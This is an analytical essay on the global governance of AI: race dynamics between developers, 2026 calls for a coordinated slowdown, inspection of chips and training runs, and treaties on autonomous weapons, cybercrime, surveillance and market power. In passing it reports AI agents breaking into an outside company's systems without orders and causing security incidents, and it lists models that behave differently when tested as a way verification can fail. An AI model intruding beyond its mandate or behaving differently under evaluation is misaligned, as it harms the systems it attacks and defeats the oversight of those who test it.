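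A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's project succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A small cut in safety improves a team's odds but makes a disaster more likely if it wins. The two effects balance at a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. The table applies the formulas for this case and two others. It sets *μ* to 1, so a team can gain as much by dropping every precaution as by having the largest possible advantage in capability.

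| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% chance of disaster | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In all these cases, a disaster is more likely when there are more teams or more enmity between them. It is also more likely when teams know where they stand, because a team that finds out it is weak, or only just ahead, has more reason to take risks.

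This is a problem for arms control, which needs inspectors to find out what each side is doing. Inspectors may therefore do better to report whether a state has kept the rules than to reveal how capable its AI systems are. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, so information can't build trust between them. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy could hinder such trust.

### Companies ask for a slowdown

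Events in 2026 offer a rough test of the race game. In February, Anthropic issued a new version of its safety policy. According to a list by Anthropic critic Nathan Calvin, discussed in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the new version dropped a commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about the risks. The list also includes Anthropic's later comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Both are consistent with a company expecting its rivals to keep racing, but a company that simply wanted to grow might act the same way.

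Commercial pressure discourages AI companies from stopping alone. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* says that Anthropic and OpenAI both want to dominate the market before going public, which could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. It compares them with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

Companies sometimes pause without waiting for others. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one type after its agents caused security incidents, and that Meta delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without asking competitors to do the same. A company bears much of the loss when its own product attacks somebody, so a delay to fix the product can be worthwhile. It would bear only a small part of the loss from a global catastrophe, so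 it has much less reason to stop for years.

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among them, and the number of signatures later passed 1,300. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes the letter as a call for the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The signatories were asking for a way to slow down together, which is what players in an assurance game need.

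Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks. He now thought an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the danger. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support.

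He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same continuous access that employees have, and said Anthropic would provide desks, badges and laptops. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* reports that he also asked Washington for possible exemptions from antitrust law, since companies that agree to delay products together can look like a cartel. Finally, he wanted democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments, so that Chinese companies would not speed up while American ones slowed down.

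President Trump refused, saying he wanted to keep America's lead over China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. He also called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax". Someone who sees so little risk in AI and so much to gain from winning will race whatever the rival does.

His government has still restricted particular models. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, and Mythos later returned in a limited form with more safeguards, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). A government can refuse to slow the race and still stop a product it considers unsafe, because withdrawing one model for a few weeks gives up little of its lead.

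Beijing also rejected the calls, describing them as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had written in the same essay that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Beijing could reasonably read that as a proposal that China slow down and stay behind.

Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, argue that the US and Chinese governments both recognise the risks but worry that restraint would help the other. If so, they are in an assurance game, where each would accept limits if it trusted the other to do the same, and the main obstacle is a lack of trust. But Trump's remarks suggest that he sees too little danger to want limits even if he trusted China to keep them. Chinese leaders' private estimates of the danger are unknown.

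### Do such calls protect the leaders?

Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) urges readers to take Anthropic's warning seriously, "but not as cover for entrenching US labs or escalating rivalry with Beijing". Others are harsher. In Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*, Constellation Research analyst Holger Mueller said Amodei's push for regulation looked like a market leader's attempt to "freeze the market". The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* warns of regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes the rules to protect itself. Semafor reports that the chiefs of Anthropic and OpenAI have also asked Washington to restrict the use of powerful Chinese models in the United States.

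The race game shows how a leader can sincerely want a slowdown that also protects its advantage. Suppose a slowdown preserves the current ranking, so mutual restraint is worth 3.5 to the leader and 2.5 to the follower, while racing alone is still worth 4 to either. The leader then prefers mutual restraint to racing alone once the risk passes 12.5%, but the follower does so only above 37.5%. If both sincerely put the risk at 25%, the leader will want a slowdown and the follower will not.

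A proposal is better judged by its details than by its author's motives. A limit on the largest training runs would affect the leading companies first. Expensive paperwork for every developer would hurt small companies most, and a ban on foreign models would remove competitors. Anthropic gives up some secrecy by giving outsiders a desk and a badge, which is modest evidence of sincerity. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported such access but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of companies.

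### What an inspector would need to find out

The plan in Axios' *First look* (2026) calls for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Verifying it would require inspectors to know how many advanced chips each state has, where they are and what they are being used for.

| What inspectors need to know | Main methods | How they can fail |
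|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist and who owns them | Factory records, serial numbers, tracking of each sale | Smuggling, forged records, chips sold before tracking began |
| Where the data centres are | Satellite images, suppliers' records, visits | Hidden rooms, many small sites |
| Whether chips are training a large model | Logs on the chips, devices on network cables, cameras | Tampering, splitting the work between sites |
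| What people do with a finished model | Tests, interviews, whistleblowers | Secret copies, models that behave differently in tests |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification, so that a cheat who gets past one might still be caught by another. Data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, and the suppliers of those parts could help reveal a hidden site. Cameras could show whether anyone moves the chips or tampers with the monitoring equipment. Inspectors could also compare a building with its plans to check for secret computer rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares nuclear plants with theirs.

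Tracking chips from owner to owner would start with a large gap, because inspectors would have to either find the chips smugglers have already brought into China or accept a Chinese total they couldn't confirm.

Inspectors who have a complete list of a state's chips don't need to examine every one. Suppose a state declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors pick 300 at random and can read a reliable record of each chip's work, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one used in the run. If the run uses only 1,000 chips, their chance falls to 26%. Sampling from the list can't find chips that aren't on it, however many inspectors examine.

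Inspections also have to be frequent enough to catch a training run before it ends. A run that takes 90 days on 10,000 chips would take about nine days on 100,000 if the work could be divided perfectly. Monthly visits might then discover the violation only after the state had finished the model and copied it elsewhere. Alarms that report during training would help, but the inspected state would have to allow foreign equipment to operate inside its data centres.

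*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests reducing inspectors' work by excluding computers that are too weak for large training runs. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre, check their type and ignore most ordinary processors. They would then need evidence that the remaining computers were doing permitted work. Switching all of those computers off would be easier to check, but it could shut down valuable businesses and critical services.

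Better methods of distributed training would undermine both the exclusions and the chip monitoring. If a developer can link many small sites into one large run, an inspector can't safely ignore any of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that training spread over thousands of consumer devices would defeat the layers that monitor AI chips. Engineers have to plan a project split between many small data centres, so a whistleblower among them could still reveal it, though they are least likely to speak up in a state that would jail them.

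### Why AI is harder to check than nuclear material

In June 2023, OpenAI's chief executive and the UN secretary-general were suggesting an international agency for AI like the IAEA. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* argued that the two technologies are too different for this to work. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and each kilogram can be used in only one bomb. The IAEA can therefore measure how much a plant holds and look for missing material. It aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium within a month.

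A thief can copy a trained AI model without removing anything, and the copies can run in several countries at once. Chips that serve a hospital in the morning can train a weapons model at night. An IAEA inspector can recognise uranium enriched for a bomb, but a room full of working chips looks the same whatever they are calculating. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

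Chips share some features with nuclear material. Very few factories can make the best ones, and a large training run needs many of them in constant communication, often for weeks. A cluster of 100,000 H100s uses about 150 megawatts of electricity, enough for a small city, and its power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide from satellites.

Running a finished model can take far less computing power than training one. A police force can run a small open-weight model on a single server, and an army can install one in a drone. A drone that requires human approval for each attack might no longer require it after a software update that an inspector would never see. Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from use. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the successful attempts, and much of that work looks like ordinary use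 to someone monitoring the chips.

Closer inspection would reveal more but could expose secrets. An inspector who can read a company's code might pass its best ideas to a competitor, and one who can copy the model's parameters could take the whole product. A list of data centres would also help a rival that wanted to sabotage them.

Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem in the 1990s. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on devices that would measure secret weapons material and show the inspector only a green or red light. A device in a data centre could similarly report only whether a run had exceeded the agreed limit. This would avoid the danger described in *Racing to the Precipice*, because it would reveal a violation without revealing who was ahead. But the inspected state would fear that the device was being used to spy on it, while the inspector would fear that the state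 had rigged it. Both would have to examine its design before trusting it.

Verification equipment takes time to build and test. IFP recommends that Washington use its talks with China to prepare verification measures and that national AI institutes jointly develop the technical skills needed. This preparation would be useful even if neither government wants a deal yet. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when governments would have little time to invent an inspection system.

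### Shared dangers and useful ones

Boulanin and colleagues describe managing AI risks as a collective action problem that needs international coordination. Their argument is most convincing for accidents and for attacks by criminals or terrorists, because neither Washington nor Beijing gains when a gang shuts down hospitals or a developer loses control of a system. Some useful measures need little inspection. A state that promises to protect its most dangerous models from thieves has its own reasons to keep that promise, and a warning about a software flaw helps the recipient even if the sender can't be trusted on anything else.

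Limits on states' own cyber operations are hard to agree on because each government wants to stop foreign hackers and keep its own. In military uses of AI, rivals share some interests but not others. Both sides would be safer if people kept control of nuclear launches, and they would give up little military power under such a rule. But a limit on sensors that find submarines could take away a large advantage from the country with the best ones. Countries that host the leading AI companies benefit from the concentration of economic power, so they might accept only limits that also keep newcomers out.

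A treaty limiting the use of AI for repression would need the signatures of governments that benefit from repression. A ruler who uses AI to find dissidents loses nothing when another ruler does the same, so neither has a reason to limit the practice in return for the other doing so. Better verification wouldn't change this, and the people who would gain most from a limit take no part in the negotiations.

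Repression also makes it harder for states to agree about the dangers they share. Anthropic counts a Chinese Communist Party lead in AI among the greatest threats, because AI could automate repression. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, but many people with no stake in the AI industry share this fear. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such fear would count as high enmity, which leads rivals to take more risks to win. American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar conflict in 1972, and they agreed to limit missiles but left the treatment of Soviet dissidents out of the treaty.

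## Which international rules exist and which risks they reach

Governments have agreed on rules for AI where it was easy and left out what their armies and intelligence services cared about most. The binding texts mostly exempt national security, and the texts about armed forces are mostly voluntary.

### War: the talks in Geneva

The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians, and they may not launch an attack they expect to harm civilians excessively compared with the military gain. Governments that oppose a new treaty think these rules are enough, since a commander who breaks them is equally guilty whatever the weapon. Supporters of a treaty reply that commanders can't judge an attack properly if the weapon will pick its target hours later, and that a court may find nobody who intended the result. The International Committee of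 the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. If each party independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a text, the chance that none would object would be about 28%.

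The CCW's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed formal negotiations, and about 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A month earlier, 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly.

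Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the conference weakened its text on the last night. Supporters of legal rules first gave up the word "protocol", which would have meant a binding treaty, and accepted "instrument" instead. At about two in the morning, they were still asking to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected both to the word "negotiate" and to including prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three the text contained neither. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. A group of government experts will recommend whether it should be binding.

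In 2019 the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. The word "elaborate" is less significant in the mandate of the CCW's experts, because that mandate does not specify a convention and the experts cannot settle disputes by vote. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the CCW result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

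Accounts differ on who was to blame. Løvold, who favours a treaty, holds both Russia and the United States responsible. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage, says diplomats accused Russia of bad faith but thought the Americans were looking for a compromise. It also lists Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of binding law, but describes European states in general as open to a new protocol.

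When a few states block a treaty in a forum that requires consensus, its supporters can take it elsewhere. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, so its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote a few days later. Other groups of states wrote their own bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. Such treaties can still make a weapon less respectable and harder to buy, but members may leave when they feel threatened. Five countries that border Russia have left the mine ban since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

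Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out much of the danger that AI poses in war. A system that recommends targets for an officer to approve is not an autonomous weapon, even if the officer spends only 20 seconds on each one. A language model that advises a general to escalate is not one either. No international rule deals with the fear that a rival will make a breakthrough in AI, though that fear could lead to preventive war.

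### War: summits and promises of human control

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover more uses of AI than the Geneva talks, but their texts are voluntary. In The Hague in 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to use military AI responsibly. In Seoul in 2024, 61 states endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the final text, and the United States and China did not sign. A state that signs one of these texts and ignores it faces no penalty, though military lawyers who want stricter rules at home can cite it.

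Pledges about nuclear weapons are narrower, and more of the relevant states support them. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use them. Russia has made no comparable promise.

States give up very little by making these pledges, because hardly any leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. The pledges are therefore easy to agree on and probably easy to keep, even though outsiders can't check them. But the 2024 statement doesn't cover the software that warns leaders of an attack. A person who controls the decision can still be misled by a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov nearly was in 1983.

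Donald Trump and Xi may have gone further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

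If Bessent's account is accurate, a lot depends on what counts as "major". A ship's drones could respond automatically to an approaching patrol without anyone calling it a major action, and a flash war could start that way. Two days later in Geneva, the United States still would not commit to a binding treaty. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump had also rejected global AI regulation during the trip.

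### Cyber operations: norms, crimes and a hotline

UN members agreed on 11 voluntary norms for cyberspace in 2015. Among other things, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack its emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for such attacks. The norms concern what an attack does rather than the tools used, so they apply to AI agents without amendment. They don't forbid spying, which is how many disputed intrusions begin. No UN body rules on who carried out an attack, so the victim has to name the culprit and decide how to respond. A permanent UN forum on cyber security, the Global Mechanism, now continues the talks on these norms, and Boulanin and colleagues suggest that its working groups take up AI.

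Rules against cybercrime are easier to agree on, because almost every government wants to catch criminals. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, requires its parties to outlaw acts such as breaking into computers and to help one another collect electronic evidence. More than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, and it takes effect 90 days after the fortieth state ratifies it. An older European treaty, the Budapest Convention of 2001, has about 80 parties and similar requirements. National police and courts enforce both treaties.

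The UN convention doesn't restrain states' own hackers, and it covers accidents poorly because its definition of illegal access requires intent. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into an outside company's systems without being ordered to by their developer, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone had committed the offence.

The convention could also make repression easier. Its parties can request electronic evidence about any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that punishes online criticism with five years in prison could therefore ask another country for a critic's messages. The other country may refuse if it thinks the request is political, but a friendly autocracy probably won't.

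The United States and China dealt with accidents more directly in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which nearly match, though the Americans use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese use "AI".

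Neither of the quoted statements defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as one, and who would answer the calls. The researcher Christopher LaRoche describes a case where a channel could help. If AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, one government would have to assure the other that it had not ordered an attack.

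A phone call can't prove that a government didn't order the attack, since a government that had ordered it would deny it too. But the caller could say which servers the agents were using and how to block them. The other side could check this information, and an attacker would be unlikely to give it away. A call also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

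Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. Bessent's account focused on military decisions. He also said an American lead was the best defence against Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks, so he evidently didn't expect the dialogue to stop those attacks.

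### Repression: strong rules with large exemptions

The best-known case in which a court applied human rights law to AI surveillance shows that a court can find a violation but may be unable to enforce its ruling. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police identified him from social media and, he said, used facial recognition to catch him on the metro a few days later. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. By then Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights, and the court could not make it comply.

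The Council of Europe, the organisation behind that court, has also written the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union were among the first to sign. The treaty takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. Parties must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and that people can challenge decisions that seriously affect them.

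Parties don't have to apply the treaty to national security or defence. They are still supposed to obey other human rights law there, but the treaty's oversight procedures don't cover those areas. Each party can choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or take other suitable measures. Parties report to one another on what they have done, and they face no fine for doing too little. China did not take part in the negotiations.

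The EU's AI Act goes further in what it forbids. Since February 2025 it has banned several uses of AI, including:

- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile of their personality;
- collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database;
- using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions or religion.

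A company that breaks these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people, prevent terrorist attacks or locate suspects in serious crimes. A judge or independent authority normally has to approve each use. Police can still use facial recognition to search recorded video, as Detroit police did in the case of Robert Williams. The Act treats such searches as "high-risk", which brings duties such as human oversight. Those duties won't apply until December 2027 because of a change described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

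The Act doesn't apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Police must follow it when they investigate burglaries, but an intelligence agency that monitors political activists may not have to. The Act also doesn't stop European companies from exporting systems that they may not sell at home.

Export rules cover part of that gap. A 2021 EU regulation lists many surveillance products that companies need a licence to export. Companies sometimes need one for unlisted products too, if they know that the buyer intends to use them for internal repression. But the regulation defines these products as tools for *covert* surveillance, so ordinary street cameras with recognition software may fall outside it. The United States has blacklisted some companies, including the Chinese camera maker Hikvision in 2019 over abuses in Xinjiang. The blacklisting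 restricts what Hikvision can buy from the United States but does little to stop it selling cameras. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate their export controls, is voluntary, and China does not belong to it.

As a result, people in Europe, who can already go to court, have gained the most protection, while Uyghurs in Xinjiang have gained almost none.

### Concentration: rules about safety more than power

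The EU also has the strongest powers over the companies that build frontier AI. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, run its own tests on a model, order a company to withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

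Boulanin and colleagues, who wrote before these powers took effect, stress that the accompanying code of practice is voluntary. They report that AI companies lobbied against legal requirements and that methods for evaluating risks seemed too immature to impose by law. A company can reject the code, but it must still comply with the Act and demonstrate its compliance in another way.

These powers do little about concentration. The code lists four risks that developers should examine in particular: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Market power is not among them. The Commission could fine a company for failing to protect a model from theft, but not for being the only company able to build it. The documentation duties may help smaller companies that build on someone else's model. Otherwise Europe has to rely on competition law,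 which has the limits already described.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord has no legal force, but an auditor could make it harder to hide a secret loyalty in a model, which would reduce the risk of a coup. The accord does not reduce the companies' size or strengthen their rivals.

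Other efforts try to spread AI's benefits rather than restrain its owners. The EU lets start-ups use its public supercomputers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and affordable compute in poorer countries, with a target of $3 billion. The fund would depend on donations, and its target is less than a quarter of what ByteDance planned to spend on Nvidia chips in 2026. It could pay for a lot of training and for running small models, but it wouldn't bring another country to the frontier of AI development.

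| Risk | Instrument | Whom it binds | What it leaves out | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | Law of war | All parties to a conflict | Specific rules on autonomy | Courts, but rarely |
| War | CCW talks on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | Systems that only give advice | None |
| War | REAIM texts and nuclear pledges | Nobody legally | States that don't sign | None |
| Cyber operations | UN norms | Nobody legally | Spying | Blame and sanctions by victims |
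| Cyber operations | UN cybercrime convention | States that ratify it | States' own operations, accidents | National police and courts |
| Cyber operations | US–China incident channel | Nobody legally | A definition of "incident" | None |
| Repression | Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | National security and defence | Reports to other parties |
| Repression | EU AI Act's bans | Companies and authorities in the EU | National security, defence, exports | Fines |
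| Repression | EU controls on surveillance exports | Exporters in the EU | Tools that aren't covert | National licensing authorities |
| Concentration | EU rules on general-purpose models | Developers that sell in the EU | Market power | Commission orders and fines |
| Concentration | White House accord | Nobody legally | Market power | None in law |
| Concentration | Proposed Global Fund on AI | Nobody | Access to frontier training | None |

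### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies to deal with AI more broadly. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, with no more than two from any country. They serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but may not tell governments what to do. The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

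The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The panel presents its report there, and the chairs write a summary of the discussion, but neither document is binding.

Shared science could still make agreement easier. A state has reason to distrust its rival's warnings about the dangers of racing, but a panel with both American and Chinese members has less motive to exaggerate. However, the United States voted against the panel's membership, so its present government may not listen. The General Assembly also limited both bodies to non-military uses of AI, so most of the risk of war falls outside their scope.

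### The gap between civilian and military forums

Boulanin and colleagues found that military and civilian AI are handled separately throughout the system. Diplomats kept military AI out of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to the panel and the Dialogue, while the CCW talks and the REAIM summits have covered only AI that armed forces develop or use. This has left no obvious forum for discussing civilian AI that could endanger peace.

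Suppose a company releases an open-weight model that reads satellite images of crops, and an army adapts it to find mobile missile launchers. The company's decision to release the model may have made another country's nuclear forces less secure. The Dialogue can cover the crop model but not the army's version. The CCW's experts deal with weapons, and the model isn't a weapon. The REAIM texts could cover the army's use, but they are addressed to armed forces and came too late to influence the company's decision.

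National governments have a similar problem. Economy ministries usually promote responsible AI, while separate agencies handle hacking, crime and weapons, and the ministries and agencies don't always share what they know. The war in Ukraine has made some European governments less worried about military uses of civilian technology, because Ukraine has defended itself with modified commercial products. The European Commission has proposed funding research that has both civilian and military uses, starting in 2028.

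Three initiatives have narrowed the gap, according to Boulanin and colleagues: the EU's AI Act, a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies, and the AI safety summits that began in Britain in 2023. The G7's code has 11 recommendations, such as testing models throughout their life and reporting misuse. It is voluntary and so general that companies must decide for themselves which risks to test for and how. The first two summits gave serious attention to large-scale misuse and led several governments to set up national institutes that test AI. But at the Paris summit in 2025, the American vice president attacked some of the companies' safeguards as partisan and harmful to innovation.

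Boulanin and colleagues suggest closing the gap with a joint working group for the UN bodies that deal with chemical, biological, nuclear and conventional weapons, and with shared testing facilities for countries that can't afford their own. They don't think a new treaty or agency is required. The plan is realistic because officials could start without every government's agreement. It would help them notice dangers such as the adapted crop model, but a working group couldn't stop anyone from publishing the model.

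The largest AI companies told Boulanin and colleagues that they preferred light national regulation to rules from the UN, which they thought would be too slow. Scholars and civil society representatives thought the companies were reluctant partly for economic reasons and partly because they feared losing freedom to act. AI specialists from countries with little AI industry were keener on international rules, partly because their governments can't influence the leading companies on their own.

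### A framework convention, an agency or a deal between two powers

People who want stronger rules disagree about where to start. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the think tank CIGI, proposes a treaty that would first set the common aims of sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks and making decisions about it legitimately. States would then add protocols with specific duties, as they did with the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention of 1985 did not require states to cut production of ozone-depleting chemicals, but the Montreal Protocol did two years later.

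The main objection to a framework convention on AI is that it could take too long. States agreed quickly to protect the ozone layer, partly because only a few companies made the chemicals that damaged it and those companies could develop substitutes. On climate change, states signed a framework convention in 1992 but did not reach the Paris Agreement until 2015. AI could change radically in a fraction of that time. Willing states could save time by negotiating the first protocols alongside the convention. But a convention that needs nearly universal support would probably leave out war, since exempting defence is the easiest way to get governments to sign. The Council of Europe exempted defence from its AI convention even though most of its 46 members are allies.

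An AI agency with inspectors would have real information about what states were doing. The usual model for such an agency is the IAEA. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites, and after this was discovered in 1991, states wrote a new protocol that gave inspectors wider access. An AI agency would face technical problems in checking chips and models, and it would also have trouble punishing violations. The IAEA reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia can veto any response. Under the same arrangement, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could block action against themselves.

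*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way around the veto. An international body would certify countries whose laws meet a common standard, and members would restrict trade in AI products and chips with uncertified countries. In aviation, a country can similarly refuse flights from a state with poor safety oversight. This approach might work on a small country that needs imported chips, but it would work less well on the United States, whose companies design most of these chips.

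Such an agency would also miss most repression. Inspectors would concentrate on large data centres, while a police force can read citizens' messages with a small model on a server it already owns. Even if inspectors found the server, governments that repress their own people would be unlikely to have agreed to ban this use of it.

The quickest way to a deal on AI may be for the United States and China to negotiate it between themselves and then invite other states to join. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in less than two weeks to ban all nuclear tests except those underground, and more than 100 other states signed within months. France and China refused to sign and later tested bombs in the atmosphere, but the treaty still ended most of the fallout.

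The three governments had been discussing a test ban for years before those two weeks, and they could detect most forbidden tests from outside each other's territory. Neither is true of a limit on AI training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told reporters before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". But he thought Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in America's lead.

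A bilateral deal is the proposal most likely to further concentrate economic and political power. If the United States and China capped the largest training runs at a level only their own companies had reached, every country that joined later would be promising to stay behind. Countries without nuclear weapons made a similar promise under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and were offered help with civilian nuclear power in return. The equivalent for AI would be guaranteed access to chips and models, and the countries that accepted it would depend on the United States and China to keep supplying them.
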